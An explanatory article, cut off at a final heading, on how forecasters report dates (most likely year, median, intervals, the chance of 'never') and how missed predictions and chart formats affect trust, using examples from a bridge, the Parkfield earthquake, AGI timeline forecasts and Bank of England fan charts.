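# Communicating forecasts of dates: most-likely years, probability distributions and the effect of missed predictions on trust

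## What a forecast of a date contains

A forecast of a date is a statement about when an event will happen, such as a bridge opening, a fault producing its next earthquake, or a new technology arriving. Few forecasters believe in a single date. A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to many years, and usually some probability to the event never happening, but the public tends to hear one year. This *named year*, the year a forecast becomes known for, may have been the forecaster's most likely year, the median, or only part of a title. If that year passes without the event, people draw conclusions about the forecaster, and sometimes about a whole field.

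Statisticians, psychologists and disaster researchers have each studied part of this problem. Most of the evidence on trust comes from forecasts of weather, earthquakes, epidemics and the economy, and it applies only partly to forecasts made many years ahead. The statistical ideas are the same for all these forecasts, and a small example can introduce them.

### One forecast, several dates

In this hypothetical example, an engineer forecasts at the end of 2026 when a new bridge will open. She assigns a probability to each of the next eight years and the remaining probability to "later or never".

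| Year | Chance that the bridge opens in that year | Chance that it has opened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 14% | 20% |
| 2029 | 20% | 40% |
| 2030 | 17% | 57% |
| 2031 | 13% | 70% |
| 2032 | 10% | 80% |
| 2033 | 7% | 87% |
| 2034 | 5% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | |

The middle column is her *distribution over dates*, which consists of the probabilities she gives to the event happening in each year and to it never happening. The right-hand column is a running total, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year. For instance, she thinks there is a 70% chance that cars will be crossing by the end of 2031.

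The *modal year*, or most likely year, is the year with the highest probability, here 2029. The *median date* is the date by which she thinks there is a 50% chance that the bridge has opened. Her cumulative probability passes 50% during 2030, in early August if each year's probability is spread evenly across its months. Her *80% interval* runs from the date by which she thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge has opened to the date by which she thinks there is a 90% chance. On the same assumption, that is from mid-April 2028 to early August 2034. She gives a 10% chance that the bridge opens after the interval or never opens.

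So "2029", "the middle of 2030" and "some time between 2028 and 2034" are all honest reports of one forecast. A listener who hears only one cannot tell which kind of date it is. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a forum post, describes this confusion among people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all human cognitive work. They say "I have a two-year timeline" without saying which statistic they mean. The post's guess is that most of them mean the median. One reader replied that he usually thinks of the mode, which tends to give an earlier date.

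The author's first instinct was to use the mean, or ordinary average, but for many events the mean does not exist. If the engineer thinks there is even a 1% chance that the city abandons the bridge, the mean is infinite or undefined, because no year can be assigned to that 1%. She could average only the cases in which the bridge opens, but that would answer a different question. The post recommends stating the chance of "never" beside the date whenever it is more than negligible. The bridge table does not fully follow this advice, because its last row groups a bridge that opens in 2036 with one that is never built.

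The modal year, which is a natural one to announce, can easily be improbable when an event could happen in any of a dozen years. In the table, 2029 is the most likely year but has only a fifth of the probability. Even if the engineer's probabilities are exactly right, there is a four-in-five chance that the bridge will not open in 2029. There is a one-in-five chance that it will already be open when the year begins, and a three-in-five chance that it will still be closed when the year ends. Neither outcome would mean that she had made an error.

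Some forecasters produce a table like this by judgement and others by simulation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public projects for Congress, explains simulation in its guide to construction schedules, *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis*. The analyst lists the project's tasks, gives each a range of possible durations, and adds the risks that could delay it. A computer then draws durations at random thousands of times. Each run yields one completion date, and together the dates form the distribution. Managers can then pick a date with the chance of success they want to promise, which is 70% in the guide's example.

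### Calibration, and how little one outcome shows

The usual minimum standard for a forecast like the engineer's table is *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The statistician Dawid illustrated this with rain in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). If a forecaster gives many days a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30% of them. He applied the same test to intervals. If a forecaster issues many 75% intervals for the next day's temperature, about 75% of them should contain the actual temperature.

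Dawid points out that a forecaster who looks up how often it rains in Denver and repeats that number every day will be well calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Statisticians therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, meaning concentrated on a narrow range, as long as they remain calibrated. Calibration is also measured over a set of forecasts, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that good calibration across many forecasts does not establish that any particular one was sound.

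A reader can therefore learn very little about a forecaster from a single bridge. Suppose it opens in 2033. The engineer gave that year a probability of only 7%, but she gave no year more than 20%, so any opening year would have had a low probability. If a rival had given 2033 a probability of 14%, a reader who began with equal confidence in the two should now favour the rival by only two to one. One outcome seriously discredits a forecaster only if she had nearly ruled it out, as the engineer would have done if she had been 99% sure that the bridge would open before 2030.

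GAO's guide describes a real case in which its analysts simulated the schedule of a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas, with 6,098 activities and 20 risks. They put the median date for the handover at March 1, 2012, and the date with an 80% chance of being met at May 17. They judged the official deadline of August 29, 2011 very unlikely to be met, and it was missed. The government accepted the building on December 14, 2011. In the simulation, the chance of handover by then was between 5% and 10%. The analysts may have been too pessimistic, but even if all their probabilities were right, up to one project in ten should finish that early. GAO adds that its results assume managers take no further steps against the risks, so good management could also have produced the early date.

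More outcomes make a forecaster's calibration easier to judge, but only slowly. Suppose an engineer gives 80% intervals for the completion dates of ten bridges whose delays are independent. Even if the engineer is perfectly calibrated, there is about a one in eight chance that six or fewer of the intervals will contain the actual date. An overconfident colleague whose "80%" intervals contain the date only 60% of the time would still get eight or more right about one time in six. Ten projects are therefore too few to tell the two engineers apart reliably, and an engineer may not build more than ten large bridges in a career.

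Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, quantified the same difficulty for elections. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. Telling two good forecasters apart would take far longer. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 89% accuracy would need 2,588 years to pull reliably ahead of a rival with 85%. These figures rest on generous assumptions, including that skill stays fixed and that each election is independent of the last. Fifty state results don't count as fifty tests, because a polling error in one state usually appears in its neighbours too.

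The finding about elections also applies to forecasts made years ahead, where the problem is, if anything, worse. Elections happen on known dates, but someone who forecasts dates for several related technologies may wait decades for the outcomes. One wrong assumption about the pace of progress will also make all of those dates wrong together.

### Misses and resolution criteria

From here on, a forecast is a *miss* if the event happens before the named year or stated interval begins, or has not happened by the time it ends. A miss does not necessarily mean the forecaster did anything wrong. If GAO had published an 80% interval for the medical centre, the December handover would have been an early miss.

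People disagree on how to describe a missed forecast even when the facts are clear. Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault in California where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In 1985, scientists at the United States Geological Survey (USGS) published a forecast of the next one. Its window was centred on 1988, and it gave a 95% probability that the earthquake would come by the end of 1992. The earthquake came in 2004. The Californian seismic network CISN writes that the timing of the prediction "clearly failed". An online textbook, LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*, calls it "sort of, but not exactly, a failure", because the forecast left a 5% probability of no earthquake by the end of 1992.

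The textbook is right about the logic, but 5% outcomes should be rare, and the official review found a flaw in the forecast that did not depend on bad luck. According to USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), the scientists had calculated their window from one specific model of the fault, which let them set aside the 1934 earthquake because it did not fit the regular pattern. They allowed for noise in the data but not for the chance that the model was wrong. Including that chance would have widened the window. Any distribution over dates can have the same omission, including the bridge table. If the engineer never considered that the contractor might go bankrupt, her 8% for "later or never" is too small, and readers cannot tell that from the table.

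Even the famous 95% came from misreading an interval. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) explains that January 1993 was the far end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% beyond each end. By 1985 everyone knew that the earthquake had not come early, so the right interval to quote was a one-sided one, which ended in October 1991. The bridge forecast can be misread in a similar way. Its 80% interval ends in August 2034, but the chance that the bridge has opened by then is 90%.

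Judging whether a forecast missed requires *resolution criteria*, the rule, written beforehand, that decides whether and when the forecast event has happened. A bridge might be said to open when the mayor cuts the ribbon, when one lane carries buses, or when all the lanes carry ordinary traffic. Those moments could be a year apart, and a forecaster who never chose among them can claim success for two different years. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the Parkfield prediction was too vague in several respects to count as a proper earthquake prediction. They also argue that the 2004 earthquake was late and differed in character from the one the scientists had described.

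Vague wording is common in old forecasts. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that many of the forecasts it examined, all made ten or more years ahead, could not be judged. One from 1964 put "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. Even a clearly worded forecast can be hard to check if data are missing. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, the checkers had to use sources with no figures for that exact year. The old forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration.

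### What "trust" measures

Trust here means willingness to rely on a forecaster. Studies measure it in different ways, and a result for one measure may not hold for another.

The easiest way to measure trust in a forecaster is to have participants read about a forecast and its outcome, then rate how credible or competent the forecaster seems (*rated credibility*). Other experiments measure *use of the next forecast*, which is whether people who have made their own estimate move towards the forecaster's new figure or ignore it. Outside the laboratory, researchers can measure *action on a warning*, such as whether residents leave the coast when officials tell them to.

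In the bridge example, people's opinion of the engineer can differ from their use of her forecast. After 2029 passes, the owner of the local ferry may tell a pollster that she is hopeless but still use her revised date to decide when to sell his boats, because nobody offers him a better one. A shopkeeper on the far bank may think highly of her but not act on her forecast, because moving the shop costs too much. A drop in ratings is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped using the forecasts, and people who ignore a warning may have reasons other than distrust.

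### The year that people remember

A headline or title can fit a single year but not a table of probabilities, and readers remember about as much as a title holds. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has published his distribution for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks that almost anyone who heard only the median, as "4 years", would take it to mean something like three to five years.

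He also suspects, though he cites no survey, that most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that the event has not happened. If he is right, most of the engineer's readers will take 2029 as a deadline and expect the bridge to be open by that December. Her table gives that a 40% chance, so even if all her probabilities are correct, she has a 60% chance of looking wrong to them.

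## Choosing which date to name

The bridge engineer's most likely year and her median date are close together, so it matters little which one she announces. For a technology nobody has built yet, the two can be years apart, and the mean can be later than both, because distributions over arrival dates usually have a long tail on the late side.

### Why the late tail is longer

An event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today, but there is no limit to how late it can happen. Uncertainty about speed also spreads the possible dates further on the late side than on the early side. If a research programme needs four more years at its expected pace, it would finish two years early at double that pace and four years late at half of it. Statisticians call a distribution with a longer late tail *skewed to the right*.

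Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, published a strongly skewed forecast in *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario. His median date for AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company was mid-2032. His 10% date, mid-2027, was five years earlier, and his 90% date, 2085, was more than fifty years later.

A common mathematical model for waiting times like these is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. It arises when many independent factors each multiply the waiting time. Two numbers define it: the median *m*, and a spread σ (sigma), which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The other two candidate dates follow from them:

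- mode = *m* × e^(−σ²)
- mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

If the time until an event has a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and σ = 1, the mode is 4e^(−1), or about 1.5 years, and the mean is 4e^(0.5), or about 6.6 years. A forecaster who holds this distribution and announces "most likely in about a year and a half" is accurately reporting the mode, but there is an 84% chance that the date will pass without the event. The mode and mean are much closer when uncertainty is lower. With σ = 0.5 and the same median, the mode is 3.1 years and the mean is 4.5.

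Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, with its peak in 2028 and its tail reaching past 2050, has a similar shape. A lognormal forecast made at the same time with a median of 4 years and σ = 1 would match the early part quite well, since both have a 10% date in 2027 and a median in 2030. But the lognormal's 90% date is in 2040, and Kokotajlo's is at least ten years later. In Forethought, Ord shows that forecasts made in 2023 by Kokotajlo and the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil had the same general shape, even though their medians were very different.

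The mean is almost useless as a date to announce when the tail is this long, because it depends heavily on when a very late arrival would come, and hardly anyone has a considered opinion about that. In the AI Futures Project post of December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. (The later chart that Ord describes shows more than 10%.) Moving that 6% from around 2060 to around 2200 would make the mean more than eight years later without changing the mode or the median.

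### The mode depends on the units

The mode has its own weakness, since it depends on how the forecaster divides up time. Ord also gives Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term in Forethought. The current term, which ends in January 2029, has a 28% chance, the next term 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. So the most likely year, 2028, is in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. Both statements correctly summarize the same distribution, but two newspapers that each printed a different one would seem to disagree.

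Changing the time scale can also move the mode. People often judge waiting times by proportion, so the difference between one year and two feels as large as the difference between five and ten. If the scale gives each doubling the same width, instead of each year, the peak of the lognormal example moves from 1.5 years to 4 years, even though the forecaster's probabilities haven't changed.

The median stays at 4 years on both scales because stretching or squeezing the time axis does not move any probability from one side of the median to the other. Grouping the years into terms does not either. The same is true of all *quantiles*, which are dates defined by a cumulative probability, such as the 10% date and the 90% date.

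### What different scoring methods reward

Forecasters usually know that somebody will compare their date with the outcome, and the method of comparison affects which date they should name. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) demonstrated this with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's price. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).

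The statistician lost because she reported the mean of a skewed distribution, when the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. A third forecaster, who had the same knowledge but reported the median, scored 0.86.

A forecaster scored on absolute error does best, on average, by naming the median date. Suppose she loses one point for every day between her named date and the event. Naming a date one day later saves her a point if the event comes after the original date and loses her a point otherwise. Moving later therefore improves her expected score as long as there is more than a 50% chance that the event comes after the date she has named, so she should stop at the median.

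The table below applies several scoring methods to the lognormal example, with its median of 4 years and σ of 1. The forecaster has the same beliefs in every row.

| Scoring method | Waiting time that gets the best expected score |
|---|---|
| Hit or miss, within a few days | 1.5 years |
| Hit or miss, within 1 year either way | 1.8 years |
| Hit or miss, within 3 years either way | 3.3 years |
| Hit or miss, within a factor of two | 4.0 years |
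| Absolute error | 4.0 years |
| Squared error | 6.6 years |
| Absolute error as a percentage of the actual wait | 1.5 years |

The factor-of-two method comes from survival analysis. Gneiting cites researchers who argue that most people would accept a prediction of two months to live as reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months. The percentage method is popular in business. In three of the four business surveys he collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. He warns that the method favours forecasts that are much too low, which means dates that are much too early when the forecast is of a waiting time.

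Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the scoring method in advance, or asking them for a particular statistic and using a score that rewards reporting it honestly. A statistic is *elicitable* if such a score exists. The median is elicitable because absolute error is such a score. It is harder to find such a score for the mode.

When the possible answers are whole years, a hit-or-miss score rewards naming the modal year. If the engineer wins a prize only for naming the exact year the bridge opens, she should say 2029, which gives her a 20% chance. But Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proved that no other set of penalties always makes the most likely category the best answer. Suppose the judges accept any answer within two years of the truth. Naming 2029 then gives her a 70% chance of winning, because it covers 2027 to 2031, but naming 2030 covers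 2028 to 2032 and gives her a 74% chance, so she should name 2030.

For a date on a continuous scale, no scoring rule can guarantee that forecasters get their best expected score only by naming the most likely date. Heinrich proved this in 2014, settling a question Gneiting had left open. The proof relied on odd distributions with a very high, thin spike containing almost no probability, so one could reasonably doubt that it mattered in practice. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, then showed that the result also holds for smooth distributions with a single peak.

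Their argument can be sketched with two forecasters who consider every date between 2027 and 2037 almost equally likely. One has a very slight peak in 2028 and the other a very slight peak in 2036. Their modes are eight years apart, but their probabilities are nearly identical, so under any scoring rule both expect nearly the same penalty for answering "2028", and likewise for "2036". A rule that rewards naming the most likely year would have to make the first forecaster prefer "2028" and the second prefer "2036". For this to hold however slight the peaks are, the two answers must have the same average penalty when all the dates are equally likely. Repeating the argument for every possible stretch of time shows that the penalty cannot depend on the named date, so the rule gives forecasters no reason to name one date over another.

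Asking for other statistics and calculating the mode from them does not help either, as Dearborn and Frongillo showed in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018).

Most people who name a modal date name a whole year, so the strict form of this result doesn't apply to them. A related problem still makes their record hard to check. If a forecaster publishes many medians, about half of the events should happen before the stated dates. Modes have no such fixed fraction. The chance that the event arrives before the mode is 16% in the lognormal example and 50% for a symmetrical distribution. A list of modal years can therefore be tested for calibration only if the forecaster also published the probability of each one.

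### Stories built from the likeliest next step

Some forecasters arrive at a year by writing a scenario. They write down what they think will most probably happen next, then repeat the process from that new position. The final date can be too early even if each step is a sensible guess.

Suppose a project has three consecutive stages, and the duration of each follows an *exponential distribution* with a mean of 1 year. An unfinished stage then has the same chance of finishing in the next day, however long it has already lasted. The most likely duration (the mode) of each stage is 0 years, because at any later moment the stage may already be over. A writer who uses the most likely duration for every stage will therefore predict that all three finish today.

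The total of the three stages has a mode of 2 years, a median of 2.7 and a mean of 3. Only the mean equals the sum of the corresponding values for each stage. Adding the stages' medians, about 0.7 years each, is better than adding their modes, but it gives a total of 2.1 years, and the project has only a 34% chance of finishing by then. Real stages rarely have a mode of zero, but adding modes or medians still gives too short a total whenever the durations are skewed to the right. A stage can finish early by at most its whole planned length, but it can overrun by many times that.

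Writing down the most likely step each time also leaves out surprises. If a project has a 5% chance of a serious setback each month, the most likely next month never contains one, so a forty-month story will have no setbacks, even though the chance of forty such months in a row is about 13%. The method also leaves out unexpected breakthroughs, so its date will not always be too early. The date is too early if the missing setbacks and the skewed durations outweigh the missing breakthroughs, which seems usual for large projects but is less certain for a new technology.

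In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that *AI 2027* probably included too few surprising events. He acknowledged that adding more would give critics more to attack, because any particular wild event is very unlikely.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that the most probable combination of several unknown quantities need not contain the most probable value of each one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is developed without setbacks and arrives in 2027. In each of twenty other possible courses of events, a different setback delays it until 2029, and each of these has a 2% chance. The most probable single course of events leads to 2027, even though the technology is four times as likely to arrive in 2029.

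A similar gap can appear inside a computer model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the "arrival date with median parameters" separately from the median arrival date. The modellers get the first by running the model once with every uncertain input set to its median, and the second by taking the median of many simulated runs, as GAO did for the medical centre. According to the post, the two dates sometimes differ significantly.

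In the three-stage project, for example, a single run with median inputs gives 2.1 years, while the median of many simulations is 2.7. The direction of the error depends on the structure of the model. If the stages ran in parallel and the project finished when the slowest did, the single run would give 0.7 years and the median of the simulations would be 1.6. If the stages were alternative routes to the same result, and completing any one was enough, the single run would still give 0.7 years, but the median of the simulations would be only 0.2.

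The difference matters when people compare forecasts over time. In its December 2025 post, AI Futures Project compared its old and new models by running each version once with median parameters. For a "superhuman coder", an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, one version of the old model gave January 2027, another gave September 2028, and the new model gave December 2031. This is a fair way to compare the models, but none of these dates was anyone's overall forecast. Lifland's own median for this milestone was 2030 when the old model came out, because he distrusted the model and adjusted for that.

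Several newspapers compared an old modal year with a new median-parameter date, as the AI Futures Project complained. Comparing different statistics can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. If a forecaster with the lognormal distribution names her mode in one interview and her median in the next, she will seem to have moved her forecast back by two and a half years.

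### The probability of "never"

Many published medians depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that will happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

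The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Reporting this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century.

Including it means multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8. The chance of arrival is then 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, so if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the median falls in about 2057. This figure is also approximate because it combines the panel's median answers to two separate questions, and perhaps no single expert holds exactly that pair of views.

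The correction grows quickly as the chance of arrival falls. If the experts had given 60% instead of 80%, the unconditional median would lie at the 83rd percentile of the conditional distribution. If they had given less than 50%, the unconditional median would not fall before 2100, but the conditional median could still be 2050. Two people can therefore both say "2050" even though one thinks the event is very likely and the other doubts it will ever happen.

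The experts' unconditional 80% interval has no end before 2100, because the probability never reaches 90%. Each year between 2039 and 2050 gets an average of just under 2%. If "not before 2100" were listed as a single option alongside each year from 2027 to 2099, it would almost certainly be the mode.

Even an unconditional median depends on the exact question asked. The AI Futures Project mentions a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. This 69-year difference is far larger than any gap between mode and median discussed here.

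### What each date is good for

The best date for planning depends on the costs of being early and late. Suppose that each month the ferry owner keeps his boats after the bridge opens costs him four times as much as each month he is without them before it opens. His expected loss is lowest if he sells them at the date by which the bridge has a 20% chance of being open, which is the end of 2028 in the engineer's table. A shopkeeper who loses more by moving too soon should choose a much later date. Neither of them needs the mode, and the median is the right choice only for someone who loses as much per month by being early as by being late.

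Many plans need more than one date. The next presidential term has the highest probability in Kokotajlo's forecast, but Ord points out in Forethought that it would be a mistake to prepare only for that term. Someone who did so would have no protection if the technology came during the current term, and no way to benefit from the extra time if it came much later.

A bettor should use the median for an even-odds bet on whether an event will happen before a certain date. This should be the unconditional median, because anyone who bets on arrival also loses if the event never happens. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's distribution should refuse an even bet on arrival by the end of 2028, even though 2028 is his most likely year. The chance of winning is 27%, so the bettor needs odds of at least 2.7 to 1. The modal year is the right choice only in a contest that rewards the exact year and gives nothing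 for a near miss.

Scenario writers have a better reason to use the modal year, because a story has to put its events on particular dates and no other year is more likely. They can also choose an early date to make readers think about a case they are badly prepared for. In both cases, writers can work out the date from the whole distribution first and then fit the steps to it, which avoids the bias of adding up likely steps. They can show readers how early the date is by including the cumulative probability, as in "The event happens in 2028, and there is about a one in four chance that it comes that soon."

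A headline usually has room for one number. The median is the easiest to interpret, as long as the chance of "never" is included in it or stated beside it, but it does not show how wide the distribution is. Institutions with more space can print several statistics, as the Bank of England does for inflation. Ord doubts that any single year can summarise a forecast as wide as Kokotajlo's. Writing in Forethought, he imagines a smart policymaker who has understood the forecast saying that nobody knows when this will happen, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one in five chance it falls outside that range.

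## How readers understand a date shown with its uncertainty

The bridge engineer could show the uncertainty in her forecast with her table, a curve, a range or a sentence, and readers may understand each differently. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats on the British public. It used forecasts of inflation rather than dates, but it measured people's understanding before any outcome was known, which few studies of missed forecasts do.

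### Six charts of a forecast

In the first part of this Bank of England working paper, 300 members of the public and 75 experts each looked at five charts of inflation in invented economies. The experts included economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Correct answers earned a bonus. The charts came in six formats:

- a *point forecast*, which is a single line through the most likely values
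- a *fan chart*, which adds shaded bands covering 70% and 90% of possible outcomes
- a *range*, with dotted lines enclosing 99% of outcomes
- a *box-and-whisker plot*, whose box covers 50% of outcomes and whose whiskers extend to 99%
- a *dot plot*, with one dot for the most likely value according to each of nine forecasters
- a *speedometer*, whose needle points to the most likely value on a dial divided into zones with stated probabilities

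The table gives the estimates for the general public.

| Format | Ease of understanding, from 1 to 7 | Identified the most likely value | Knew that values near the forecast were likelier than distant ones | Gave the right probability for a stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | 54% | Chart gives no probabilities |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 68% | 50% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 60% | 17% |
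| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | 60% | Chart gives no probabilities |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 3.9 | 74% | 59% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 65% | 42% |

People found the single line easiest, but many misread it. When asked how much uncertainty it showed, half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell, while the other half thought there was little. When the researchers asked how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range, more than three-quarters of the public gave a specific probability for charts that contained no probabilities. Nearly all the experts recognised that the information was missing.

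The dot plot caused a similar confusion. Its dots show how much forecasters disagree, which can be very different from how uncertain each of them is. If nine engineers all named 2029 as the most likely year for the bridge, their dots would form a single stack, even if each engineer gave that year only a 20% chance.

McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart works best overall. But the general public answered slightly more accurately with the speedometer, so the case for the fan chart depends partly on people finding it easier to read. Even with the fan chart, half the public participants and a fifth of the experts could not work out a probability. The range chart's poor result is less clear-cut, because the researchers considered one of the answers they marked wrong understandable.

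These scores can't be applied directly to forecasts of dates. An inflation chart shows uncertainty about a value at each point in time, whereas a date forecast shows uncertainty about the time itself. Part of the probability may also belong to "never", which can't be plotted on a time axis. The misreading of the single line seems more likely to apply to dates because it doesn't depend on the axes, and a reader who sees only "2029" has no more information about its uncertainty than the people who saw only a line.

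### How the Bank of England draws its fan

The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart in February 1996. For three years before that, it had drawn a central line inside a shaded area, which extended above and below the line by the average size of its forecast errors over the previous ten years. Britton, Fisher and Whitley write in *The Inflation Report projections* that readers often took the edges of this area for upper and lower limits, although inflation should have stayed inside it only slightly more than half the time. Readers also made too much of small changes in the line.

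To draw the fan, Bank staff start from the most likely value at each future date and move outwards in both directions, keeping the probability density equal on the two sides, until the darkest band contains 10% of the probability. They then add pairs of paler bands, each pair containing another 10%, until the fan covers 90%. The last 10% lies outside the fan, so inflation could go beyond its edges. There is a 90% chance that inflation will fall outside the darkest band, so the dark shading doesn't mean that the Bank expects inflation to fall there.

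The central line is the mode, or most likely value, of each distribution. Britton and colleagues say the chance of inflation matching it may be small. The Bank chose the mode because its forecasters began with the assumptions they thought most likely and then considered how those might be wrong. If they thought inflation was more likely to be well above the line than well below it, they needed a lopsided distribution, so they used the *two-piece normal*.

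A two-piece normal consists of the left half of one bell curve and the right half of another, scaled so that they meet at the same peak. If σ₁ is the spread below the mode and σ₂ the spread above it, then:

- probability of a value above the mode = σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂)
- mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), or about 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁)

Suppose the central line of a fan chart marks the mode, 2.5% inflation, with a spread of 1 percentage point below it and 1.5 above. Inflation then has a 60% chance of being above the line. The median is 2.8% and the mean 2.9%. Inflation also has a 6% chance of being above the 90% fan and a 4% chance of being below it. A reader who assumes 5% on each side will underestimate the risk of very high inflation.

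In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (1999), the statistician Kenneth Wallis objects to this use of the mode because it underestimates average inflation when the risks are mostly upward, although the Bank defines monetary stability in terms of average inflation over several years. He also considers the hit-or-miss penalty implied by choosing the mode unrealistic. He proposes a fan built from central prediction intervals, which leave equal probability above and below.

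The bridge engineer could use a two-piece normal for her opening date, with the wider half on the late side. This distribution would suit a forecast of AGI less well because the tail of a bell curve shrinks quickly. A curve that fits the next few years may give almost no probability to the second half of the century, and it gives none to "never" unless the forecaster adds that separately.

### What the fan does to readers' own forecasts

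Understanding a chart is different from using it. In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues paid people to make their own inflation forecasts and watched how they changed. Their summary gives 1,600 participants, but the method section describes 1,600 observations with two from each person, so there were probably about 800 people. Each run had four stages:

1. Participants saw twelve years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts. They then forecast inflation for the next three years, called years 0, 1 and 2, and gave a range for each.
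2. They saw the central bank's new forecast, either as a line or as a fan covering 70% or 90% of outcomes, and could revise their own.
3. They learned the actual inflation for year 0, which differed from the central bank's forecast by an amount and in a direction that the researchers had assigned at random. They could revise again.
4. They saw an updated forecast from the central bank, in the same format as before, and made their final revisions.

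Trust here means use of the forecast, measured by how close people's own figures were to the central bank's, which was the best forecast anyone could make in this simulated economy. For year 2, 65% of participants were within half a percentage point of the bank's forecast before they saw it, and 90% were afterwards. The line brought people's figures slightly closer to the bank's than the fan did, by an average of 0.03 percentage points.

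That small difference may show that readers understood the fan, rather than that it made them distrust the bank. Someone who learns that a forecast is uncertain has good reason to rely less on its central number and more on their own estimate.

The miss in stage 3 brought the share within half a point back down to 65%, and the updated forecast raised it to 84%. The researchers call an error "unlucky" if inflation moved away from the central bank's forecast for year 2. After these errors, people who had seen a fan stayed an average of 0.05 percentage points closer to the bank's view than people who had seen a line. The difference was 0.12 points after large unlucky errors and 0.25 points after large unlucky errors in which inflation was too high.

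McMahon and colleagues compare the fan to an insurance policy and estimate that its protection is worth about five times the initial loss of influence. But that ratio compares a loss that occurs in every case with the benefit after the most damaging kind of error. Averaged over all the errors in the experiment, the fan's benefit in stage 3 was only about 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By stage 4 there was no reliable difference between the formats even after the worst errors. The fan therefore looks worthwhile for a forecaster who fears one embarrassing miss more than a slight loss of influence, but the experiment does not show that its benefit outweighs that loss on average.

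Participants were also overconfident. The researchers asked for bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value", but between 65% and 75% of people gave a range narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the width of the range containing the middle half of past inflation. The payment scheme may explain some of this, because it paid more for narrow ranges that contained the true value. Seeing a 90% fan widened people's ranges by about 0.12 points, which left most of the overconfidence in place. A 70% fan had no reliable effect at first.

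A central bank can issue a new forecast every quarter and see the results within a year or two, which most forecasters of distant technologies cannot do. The participants in the experiment also had to keep forecasting and were paid to do it well, whereas a newspaper reader who sees a predicted date for AGI pass can stop reading about AGI.

### The argument over keeping the fan

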